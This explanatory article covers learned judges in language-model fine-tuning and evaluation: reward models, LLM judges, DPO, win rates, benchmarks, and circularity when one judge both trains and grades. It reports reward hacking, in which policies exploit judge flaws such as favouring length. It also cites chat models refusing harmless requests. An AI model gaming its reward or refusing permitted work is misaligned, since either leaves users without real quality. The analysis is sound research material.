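# Learned classifiers as stand-ins for human preference when evaluating fine-tuned language models, and the problem of circularity

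## What are learned judges, and where do they enter fine-tuning and evaluation?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Fine-tuning trains the model further, on a smaller set of examples or with some other signal of quality, so that it follows instructions, translates, or keeps to a certain tone. Its developers then want to know whether it has improved. If a task has a checkable answer, as in arithmetic, a program can grade the output. Summaries, translations and advice have no such answer, so they are usually judged by what people prefer. Asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use another trained model instead.

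A learned judge is any trained model that scores or compares text in place of a person. Developers use learned judges both to evaluate fine-tuned models and to train them, because scores that identify good responses can also serve as a training signal. An evaluation is circular when the judge depends on the signal used to fine-tune the model it is grading.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

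The best-known method for training on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the subject of Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people to mark the better one, and use those choices to train a reward model, which scores responses to predict which ones people would prefer. In the last phase, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of response that scored well more likely. The language model being trained and evaluated is called the policy, and the version from before preference training is called the reference policy.

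A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues note that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. To turn choices into numbers, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Each response has a reward *r*, and the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is the logistic function of the difference:

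$$P(1 \succ 2)=\sigma(r_1-r_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If one response has a reward of 2 and another has a reward of 1, the first wins with a probability of about 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same probability because only the difference matters, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another reward for the same prompt. A difference of 3 gives a probability of 0.95, and equal rewards give 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice. In the first example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the first response and 1.31 if the rater picked the second, so less probable choices change the model more.

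This is a fairly severe simplification. If half the raters love a blunt answer and half dislike it, it gets the same reward as the alternative, just as it would if no rater cared either way. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list reducing varied, context-dependent values to a single number among the reasons a reward can differ from what people want.

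### Kinds of learned judge

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment or toxicity classifier | A text | A probability that the text is positive, or that it is abusive |
| Scalar reward model | A prompt and one response | One number, on a scale without fixed limits |
| Learned translation metric | A source sentence, its translation and often a reference translation | A quality score |
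| LLM judge | Written instructions, a prompt and one or more responses | A written verdict: a winner, a tie or a mark |

A classifier covers one narrow property, so a cheerful film review that never mentions the film can still get a high sentiment score. A scalar reward model is meant to score a much wider range of qualities. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that, as Lambert describes, turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number.

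Translation researchers have their own learned judges. COMET scores a translation using a reference, while CometKiwi uses only the source sentence and the translation, a task called quality estimation. Older metrics such as BLEU count the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference and involve no learning. A higher score is better on COMET but worse on MetricX, another learned metric.

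An LLM judge is a language model that researchers prompt, or sometimes fine-tune, to score or compare responses. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. Under this prompt, the judge must compare two answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, explain the comparison briefly, and output one of three codes, for the first answer, the second or a tie. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the answers' order and length, but whether a model does so has to be tested. With other prompts, the judge must give a score using a rubric, or list of criteria.

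### Training and selecting against a judge

A policy that chased reward alone could drift into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the rewards are least reliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift, and the resulting aim is KL-regularized reward maximization:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

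Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response that the policy π writes to it, and the first term is the average reward. The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the reference policy. To estimate it, developers sample responses from the policy, divide each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. The factor β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to write a certain response, the logarithm is 0.69, and a β of 0.1 subtracts about 0.07 from that response's reward.

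Rafailov and colleagues and Lambert both derive the best possible policy under this objective. It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by half a point, a β of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one about 148 times as likely as the other, whether the half point reflects better writing or a quirk of the reward model.

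Overoptimization is training past the point at which a higher score from the training signal still brings higher true quality. To find that point, researchers need a measure of true quality that they can compute, and in some experiments they define one themselves. A gold reward model is a learned judge that the experimenters define as the true preference, as Rafailov and colleagues did with a sentiment classifier for film reviews. Researchers train a proxy reward model to imitate either the gold reward model or people, then optimize the policy against it.

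Rafailov and colleagues also introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. DPO treats β times the log ratio between the policy and the reference policy as a response's reward, and trains the policy so that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chosen responses a high probability of being preferred. In its original form, DPO uses no judge during training, but if a judge chose the preferred responses beforehand, the data already contain its mistakes.

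A judge can also improve output without any training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes *n* responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x,y)$$

If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the method returns the first because it has the highest score. The method is simple and strong, but generating *n* responses for every answer takes *n* times the computation. Rafailov and colleagues used it as a baseline with up to 128 responses per prompt.

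The result that papers most often report is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's response to a baseline's. Over *N* prompts, with $y_i$ from the policy and $b_i$ from the baseline, and leaving ties aside:

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i \text{ beats } b_i\,\right]$$

Rafailov and colleagues measured a win rate of about 61% for DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge and human-written summaries as the baseline. A different judge or baseline would have given a different number for the same policy, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing both.

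### Five places where a judge can act

Suppose a team wants to turn a pretrained model into an assistant that answers questions well. The team can use a learned judge in five ways before publishing its results.

1. It can filter training data. The team scores a pool of examples and trains on the best. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, used learned metrics in this way to pick 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. When the examples are the model's own responses, the procedure is known as rejection sampling. A small worked case in Lambert has four responses to each of five prompts. Keeping the five highest scores overall means keeping two responses to one prompt and none to another, so the judge settles which questions the model practises on as well as which answers.

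2. It can label preference pairs. Olmo 3 is an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its DPO stage included 125,000 pairs with a GPT model as the judge, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Another 125,000 pairs needed no judge at all. The developers took a response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as the chosen one and a response from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one.

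3. It can give rewards during reinforcement learning. In the experiments of *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the policy wrote eight responses to each query, an LLM judge marked them, and the training algorithm compared the eight marks with one another. A coarse judge leaves little to compare: if six responses get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are ties. Rewards can also come from a program, such as a unit test or a checker for mathematical answers, and then no learned judge acts here.

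4. It can choose checkpoints or outputs. A checkpoint is a saved state of the model during training, and teams usually have several to pick from. The developers of Olmo 3 put a series of qualitative "vibe-test" questions to each candidate, as their report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes; a team can just as easily keep whichever checkpoint a judge scores highest. Best-of-n does the same for single outputs.

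5. It can grade the final model, by a win rate or an average score.

A judge that filters, labels, rewards or chooses is a training judge, even if the team would not call its work training. The evaluation judge is the one whose scores the team reports as the result. Circularity occurs when the evaluation judge depends on the signal that shaped the policy through any of those four routes, so that the score partly measures how well the policy fits the judge.

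The closest published definition is the "metric interference" of Pombal and colleagues. Normally a metric *M* scores a model's output *h(x)* for an input *x*. Under interference, the output also depends on a metric *M′*, which is either *M* or a metric spuriously correlated with it. Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among outputs at test time, and indirect when it affects the model's weights through training data or tuning. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to damage an evaluation more, and in their translation experiments it did.

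The simplest case is a single judge used for both training and evaluation. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, ran a version of DPO in which a judge labels newly generated responses during training, and they computed win rates with the same judge. They did this partly to provoke failures. With a weak judge, win rates were often above 0.9 despite drops of more than 10% on standard benchmarks.

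Looser forms of dependence are harder to spot. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reserved one model, GPT-OSS-120B, for grading alone. In some runs, however, the training judge was GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same developer, and the two may well make similar mistakes. Shared error is the correlated part of two judges' mistakes, which means that gaming one judge also raises the other's score. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a more cautious design, in which one learned metric selected translations, five other metrics graded them, and human raters checked the English-Japanese output.

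When a policy is trained on a judge and then scored by it, the score alone is not enough to distinguish real improvement from fit to the judge. The score may still be accurate, since a policy trained on a good judge may also do well with people.

### Reward models and metrics as two literatures

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that training judges and evaluation judges are largely the same. Reward models and evaluation metrics both take in generated text and return a score that should match human preference, but reward models are used to improve a model and metrics to monitor it. Researchers used to connect the two uses openly. In the 2010s, they trained translation and summarization systems with BLEU and similar overlap measures as the reward, and got clumsy text with high scores. When the learned metric BLEURT appeared, other researchers tested it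 first as a metric and then as a reward. RLHF developed separately, from work on games and robotics, and Gehrmann points out that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, cites none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation.

Gehrmann measured the gap by collecting up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searching the titles and abstracts of the works they cite for words such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the fields, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other work on rewards. Keyword matching is imprecise, and there were too few papers on LLM judges to conclude much about them, but the pattern was stable from year to year.

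Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on a reward-model benchmark where the task is to find which of two translations human raters scored higher. On the hard cases, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time for translations into Chinese and 68% for translations into German, compared with 80% and 61% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better on translations into English, scoring 71% from German and 77% from Chinese, while CometKiwi scored 59% on both. CometKiwi was not the better judge overall, but it did well enough to be worth including in the comparison, which suggests that the separation does have a downside.

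Gehrmann nevertheless advises the two fields to share methods without merging, because a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Reward models also have to cover many tasks and follow one company's policies, such as which requests to refuse, whereas a metric should mean the same thing everywhere.

It is difficult to tell from two judges' names how different they are. In a second experiment, Gehrmann asked several LLM judges whether summaries were attributable to their source articles. Their answers matched human labels on 70 to 74% of the items. If two judges of that accuracy made independent mistakes, they would agree about 60% of the time, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on 89% of items. Some of the extra agreement must come from faulty labels, since the human raters agreed with one another on only 73% of items, but Gehrmann thinks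 the two models rely on similar features in the text.

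## Why use a learned judge instead of people, and how well do the two agree?

The most obvious reason to use a learned judge is that it costs less than paying people. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates the labour cost of one human preference sample at about 1.30 dollars, based on a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least 60,000 dollars for roughly 45,000 samples. The paper's automatic pipeline cost 1.02 cents per pair for questions to an assistant and 1.94 cents for summaries, about 130 and 67 times less. Those prices include generating the conversation and both responses, and the judge voted 32 times on every pair.

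The cost ratio is similar for simpler labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) looked for German TikTok comments hostile to immigrants. People labelled 5,000 comments for $416, about 8 cents each, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. Using the model also spared people from reading the abuse. Hakimi and colleagues used its labels for training but kept human labels for the final test.

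Human annotation costs more when some of the work is unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether "they" was singular or plural. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard some people's answers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. People needed one to two hours per 100 examples. A language model takes seconds to minutes per example, so a slow one is faster than a person only if a team runs many copies at once, which it can do around the clock. The paper gives no price for the models, on the grounds that a provider's charges are not the true cost of running them.

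These differences determine which evaluations are possible. Banerjee and colleagues tested each model on 2,048 comparisons. At 1.30 dollars per comparison, human evaluation of a single model would have cost about 2,660 dollars, more than twice the largest budget they gave any model trained purely on synthetic data. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) estimates that its full evaluation would have required about 20,000 human judgments. The researchers instead had people check six of the comparisons, with 250 judgments for each, and people and the judge favoured the same side in all six. A cheap judge also lets a team score every checkpoint. Rafailov and colleagues could plot GPT-4 win rates over the course of training because they didn't have to recruit raters for each point.

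Learned judges also make evaluations easier to repeat. A team that keeps a copy of an open-weight judge (one whose parameters anyone can download) can grade next year's method with the same judge and instructions as this year's. A crowd of raters will have changed by then, and a commercial model may have changed too if its provider updates it. Single verdicts still vary. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, a vote matched the majority of the 32 votes on its pair 92% of the time for assistant questions and 88% for summaries.

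### Why a noisy judge can still rank models

A judge that is often wrong about single responses can be right about which model is better. Suppose people prefer a policy's response in a share *w* of comparisons, and the judge reverses their choice with probability *e*, whichever model wrote the better response. Then:

$$\text{measured win rate}=w(1-e)+(1-w)e=e+(1-2e)\,w$$

If the true win rate is 60% and the judge is wrong 30% of the time, the measured win rate is 54%. The errors pull every win rate towards 50%, but as long as the error rate *e* is below one half, the better of two policies still comes out ahead on average. More comparisons make the smaller gap detectable. With 2,048 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so 54% is clearly above 50%. At Banerjee and colleagues' rates, having the judge make these comparisons would cost about 21 dollars, which would pay for only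 16 human judgments. The standard error on 16 judgments is 12 points, which is too large to tell 60% from 50%.

Good evidence for this effect comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues) compared judges with these votes. On hard prompts, GPT-4o matched 67.7% of individual votes, excluding ties. Its ranking of 20 models still had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from the votes (1 means an identical order).

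The argument depends on the judge's errors being unrelated to which model wrote the response. In the same comparison, a baseline that picks by length alone matched 59.8% of votes, fairly close behind GPT-4o, but its ranking of the models correlated only 0.34 with the human ranking. Its mistakes all favor wordy models, so extra comparisons won't remove them. LLM judges have similar biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) showed people and five judges 30 pairs that contrasted plain prose with markdown, the markup for headings and bullet points. Four of the judges chose the markdown version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the gaps are large.

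### The human check in the DPO paper

In a well-known 2023 check, Rafailov and colleagues compared how people and a now-outdated version of GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts. They tested a simple prompt, in which they asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important points, and a concise prompt, in which they also asked for a summary without unimportant details. They added the second because, with the simple prompt, GPT-4 tended to choose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

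They compared three sets of summaries with the same baseline, which was a set of summaries from a policy trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The baseline summaries were sampled at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word. The three sets came from DPO, a model with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the PPO policy at temperature 1, where its output is much more random.

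| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (simple) and people | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (concise) and people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
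| Agreement, people with one another | 65% | not measured | 87% |

All three graders ranked the sets in the same order, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that it was a reasonable stand-in. This seems fair, although the 65% agreement between people is a low standard. If each person sides with the majority view equally often, 65% agreement between two people implies that each matches the majority about 77% of the time. A judge that always gave the majority view would therefore agree with a randomly chosen person on about 77% of comparisons. GPT-4 did about as well as one additional human rater, but less well than a panel would have done.

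The win rates are less reassuring. The paper's main question was whether DPO beats PPO, and GPT-4's answer depended on the wording of the prompt. People favoured DPO, as did GPT-4 with the concise prompt, but with the simple prompt GPT-4 favoured PPO. Yet on these comparisons GPT-4 agreed with people more often with the simple prompt (70%) than with the concise one (67%). This is possible because every mistake lowers agreement, but mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate. If the percentages refer to the same comparisons, GPT-4 with the simple prompt turned about 20 in every 100 from a DPO win into a loss and about 10 the other way. With the concise prompt the figures were about 18 and 14, so it made slightly more mistakes but came closer to the human win rate.

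GPT-4 gave the SFT model a win rate 11 to 16 points lower than people did. With 122 respondents, the human figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. GPT-4 would also have shown a larger benefit from preference training than people found. From SFT to DPO, the win rate rises by 22 points with the concise prompt and by 15 points with human judges. Rafailov and colleagues chose the concise prompt for their main results after seeing that its win rates were closer to the human ones, so these comparisons do not independently test that prompt.

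GPT-4 was not used to train any of these models. People supplied the preference data and the choices used to train PPO's reward model. The human check therefore supports using an outside judge on policies trained on human choices. It does not test what happens when a policy has trained on the judge's own labels, as in the paper's sentiment experiment, where one classifier both labelled the training pairs and scored the results.

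### Agreement depends on the task and on the people

Agreement varies widely across more recent studies, and is high when the question is narrow. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, has a judge decide whether a response commits a particular violation described in a rubric. The judge agreed with people on 86.7% of items, while people agreed with one another on 88.9%. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical literature, reports agreement with experts ranging from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%.

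Agreement is lower on open-ended preferences. Banerjee and colleagues compared their evaluation judge, GPT-OSS-20B, with two of the paper's authors, who labeled 50 comparisons per task. For assistant questions, the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with one 72% of the time and with the other 76%. For summaries, the two people agreed only 60% of the time, and the judge agreed with one 78% of the time and with the other 66%. With 50 items, each of these figures could easily be off by more than ten points.

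Agreement also depends on whose opinions are used, which a single percentage doesn't show. One judge in the healthcare review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports a more extreme case in SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. Depending on which quality of the summaries was rated, one judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

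Carelessness among the crowdworkers does not seem to explain the disagreement, because each worker's ratings had a correlation of over 0.6 with the average of the other four. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. When Narayanan increased the judge's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd stayed near zero. The crowd's ratings differed from article to article but hardly at all between the 16 systems that had written the summaries, so they were of little use for ranking systems. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also did a second round in which they could see one another's scores. Narayanan does not claim to know why the two groups disagreed or which was right.

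Judges and people can also agree poorly because the people disagree with one another. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three annotators and three LLM judges score legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the people (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Each judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score, and the paper concludes that the judges share a pattern of their own. They may, but an average of three people who agree so little is mostly noise. By a standard formula for the reliability of averages, even a perfect judge's scores would have an expected correlation of only about 0.5 with it.

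### Testing judges on fixed comparisons

Researchers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of comparisons with known answers. Until 2024 they mostly used data left over from earlier RLHF projects. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* that accuracy on those sets has a ceiling of 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed with one another. The paper's benchmark, RewardBench, has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response that a person has verified. Many of the rejected responses have a definite fault, such as a bug in the code or a fluent answer to a slightly different question. A reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. The best open reward model at the time reached 89%.

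*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In most areas the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. The ties area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have seen them in training. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

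Malik and colleagues first tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it works in best-of-n sampling. Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the responses it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. This is strong evidence that accuracy on fixed comparisons carries over to choosing among new responses from an ordinary model, although most of the seven tests have checkable answers and measure little about style or tone.

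Then they used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 with PPO. Before this training the model averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests. Five of the runs show the pattern:

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu, deliberately spoiled | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
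| Tulu 3 | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Very bad reward models produced bad policies, but above a score of about 50, the benchmark no longer predicted how good the policy would be. The highest-scoring of the 17 reward models was also the best at picking responses, but training with this model, which started from a different language model than the policy did, improved the policy by less than half a point. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse than expected from their scores. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with older benchmarks, and they recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model.

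### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Malik and colleagues measured the trained policies on automatic tests, whereas Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge them in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena with 2,555 prompts that have checkable answers and 32 responses each. To validate it, they gave nine well-known reward models the same 8,000 prompts, each with 16 responses written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and one from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected response. They then trained nine copies of Llama with DPO, one on each reward model's pairs, and put them on Chatbot Arena. Over six days in September 2024, visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

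The choice of judge mattered. The untrained Llama had an Arena score of 1178. The best of the nine policies, trained on the choices of a reward model called Athene-RM-70B, reached 1216, so people would prefer it to the untrained model about 55% of the time. Three others scored clearly higher than the untrained model, one slightly higher and four slightly lower. Because people did the final grading, this is direct evidence that training on a learned judge can produce gains that people notice, though it does not always do so.

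Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of the Arena score, and the benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with that score. A reward model's ability to rank whole models had almost no predictive value. For instance, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models on hard prompts with a correlation of 0.95 but matched only 57% of individual votes, and the policy trained on it scored 1173. A reward model can therefore be good at ranking models, which is the task of an evaluation judge, but poor at choosing between two responses to the same prompt, which is the task of a training judge.

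RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. This is only weak evidence against RewardBench, since Frick and colleagues had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and small differences among top-scoring models mean little. The 0.77 is also uncertain. With nine data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues had looked through many metrics and subject areas for the best predictor. They note that they tested only one base model and one training method. In their version of DPO, the reward model labels the data once, before training begins, so training is unlikely to expose many of the reward model's weaknesses.

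### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, had already argued that we should not expect these scores to agree. They call the problem objective mismatch, a term from robotics and control, where a system may learn a model of its surroundings that is accurate on average but unhelpful for the task. RLHF has three parts, each with its own measure of success. Reward models are trained for accuracy on collected comparisons, policies are trained for high reward, and evaluation measures what users want or benchmarks test. Nothing in the method guarantees that a rising reward means a better model, though developers commonly assume it does. Lambert and Calandra point to chat models that hedge, ramble or refuse harmless requests, as when Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Theirs is a position paper without experiments, and later benchmark studies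 measured the gap.

The gap arises because accuracy is an average over a particular set of responses, and training changes which responses the policy writes. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses contain some empty phrase, and the reward model wrongly gives them an extra half point. This flaw barely changes accuracy on a fixed test set drawn from the reference policy, because it affects so few comparisons. But with a β of 0.1, the best policy under the KL-regularized objective makes each of those responses about 148 times as likely relative to the rest. If nothing else distinguishes them, their share rises from 1% to 60%, so the same reward model now scores most of the policy's responses wrongly.

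Frick and colleagues' data fit this account. A reward model's score in its weakest subject areas predicted the human votes better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80, and they suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area. Training can also make the judge's task harder simply by improving the policies being compared. In the DPO paper, GPT-4 agreed with people 85 or 86% of the time when one policy was plainly bad, but only 67 to 70% of the time when both were good. A test set full of obvious contrasts will therefore overstate how well a judge can tell two strong policies apart.

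The problem persists with larger models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained policies on reward models of several sizes and found that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better result on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark graded by an LLM judge. The policy trained on the 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths were much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one.

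Checking a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts may be a better test. *R-Align* (2026) studied judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On three benchmarks, the accuracy of the verdicts correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the policies trained on them. When the test also checked whether the reasons were sound, the correlation on one benchmark rose from 0.37 to 0.95. The judges' verdict accuracies on that benchmark were all between 73% and 76%, too close together to distinguish the judges well. Still, a judge that picks the right response for a bad reason, such as its length, will also reward length in wrong responses.

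## What does an experiment show when a classifier is taken as the true preference?

Tests of agreement measure how closely a judge matches people. Some experiments instead use a gold reward model, whose scores count as the true preference even if people would disagree. Researchers can then calculate exactly how well a training method has done by that standard.

An experiment that treats a classifier as the true preference can support claims about optimization, for example that one algorithm reaches a higher score than another with the same drift from the reference policy. To claim that readers like the new text better, researchers also need evidence that the score rises and falls with readers' opinions.

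### A mock labeler and human labelers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues wanted to know how many choices a person would have to make before a policy learned what that person liked. To study this without collecting human labels, they built a mock labeler. They trained a small classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. They then defined the true reward of a text as the classifier's log odds that it was positive (a probability of 0.9 gives log odds of about 2.2). The policy, a small version of GPT-2, wrote 24-token continuations of book excerpts, where a token is a word or piece of a word. For each excerpt, the mock labeler always picked the continuation with the highest reward.

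A reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices could bring the policy to nearly the same score as training directly on the classifier. Because Ziegler and colleagues knew the reward function, they could also estimate the best possible policy's score at each KL divergence, by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them. Their trained policies were still well below that score after generating two million continuations in training, but longer training closed most of the gap. Researchers can't measure this kind of shortfall against human preferences, because they can't write down the function to be maximized.

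Next, people had to choose "positive and happy" continuations, and a policy was trained on 5,000 of their choices. In a comparison over 1,024 excerpts with three raters each, the raters preferred this policy to one trained on the mock labeler's classifier on 77% of the excerpts. So a policy can score well on a classifier and still lose badly to one trained on fairly few human choices.

The classifier may still have helped. The raters preferred the human-trained policy to the original model on 88% of excerpts. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds here, the two figures together imply that people would prefer the classifier-trained policy to the original model about 69% of the time. The classifier's task was also hard, because it had learned from product reviews and the policy was writing fiction. The human-trained policy had an advantage because the raters came from the same company, and had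 the same instructions, as the people whose choices had trained it. Circularity can therefore occur with human judges too, and Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that the policy fits the raters without showing that the ratings capture what matters.

### The film-review experiment in the DPO paper

The best-known experiment of this type is the sentiment test that Rafailov and colleagues used to compare DPO with PPO. It went as follows.

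1. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews from the IMDb website. This gave them the reference policy.
2. They took 25,000 openings of reviews, each two to eight tokens long, and sampled four completions of each from the reference policy.
3. Four completions make six possible pairs, so they had 150,000 pairs in all. A ready-made sentiment classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, scored the completions, and the more positive one in each pair became the chosen response.
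4. They trained policies on these pairs with DPO, with PPO and with two simpler methods. One of the simpler methods imitates the chosen completions, and the other also makes the rejected ones less likely. For PPO, they first had to train a reward model on the pairs. There were 22 runs in total, most of them differing in how tightly they held the policy to its starting point.
5. After every 100 training steps, they sampled completions of test prompts from each policy. They recorded the average score from the same RoBERTa classifier and the KL divergence from the reference policy.

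Each measurement is a point on a plot of reward against KL divergence. The plot needs both axes because a policy can usually get a higher reward by diverging more. Suppose one algorithm reaches a reward of 0.90 at a divergence of 5 and another reaches 0.92 at a divergence of 15. The first may well be the better optimizer, since it diverged much less. A fair comparison looks at the algorithms' rewards at the same divergence, using each one's frontier, which is the best reward it achieves at each divergence. DPO's frontier was above PPO's at every divergence.

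Ordinary PPO might have done worse than DPO because its reward model had learned the classifier's preferences badly. To check this, Rafailov and colleagues also ran PPO-GT (for "ground truth"), which used the classifier's own scores as rewards. They tried an off-the-shelf implementation and one of their own, with normalized rewards and further tuning. DPO still had the better frontier, although it had seen only which completion won each pair. Some of the difference must therefore come from the optimization itself rather than from a poor reward model.

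### What the film-review result supports

The experiment is completely circular, since the same classifier produced the labels and graded the results, and PPO-GT trained on it directly. This is an advantage for a claim about optimization, because the experiment tests which algorithm best maximizes a known function, and the grader has to be that function. With a different classifier as the grader, a low score could mean either that the algorithm had failed or that the two classifiers disagreed.

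For this model, this task and these implementations, DPO maximized the classifier's score more efficiently than PPO did. PPO might still have caught up, since it is sensitive to its settings, and longer training closed most of the gap to the optimum in earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues.

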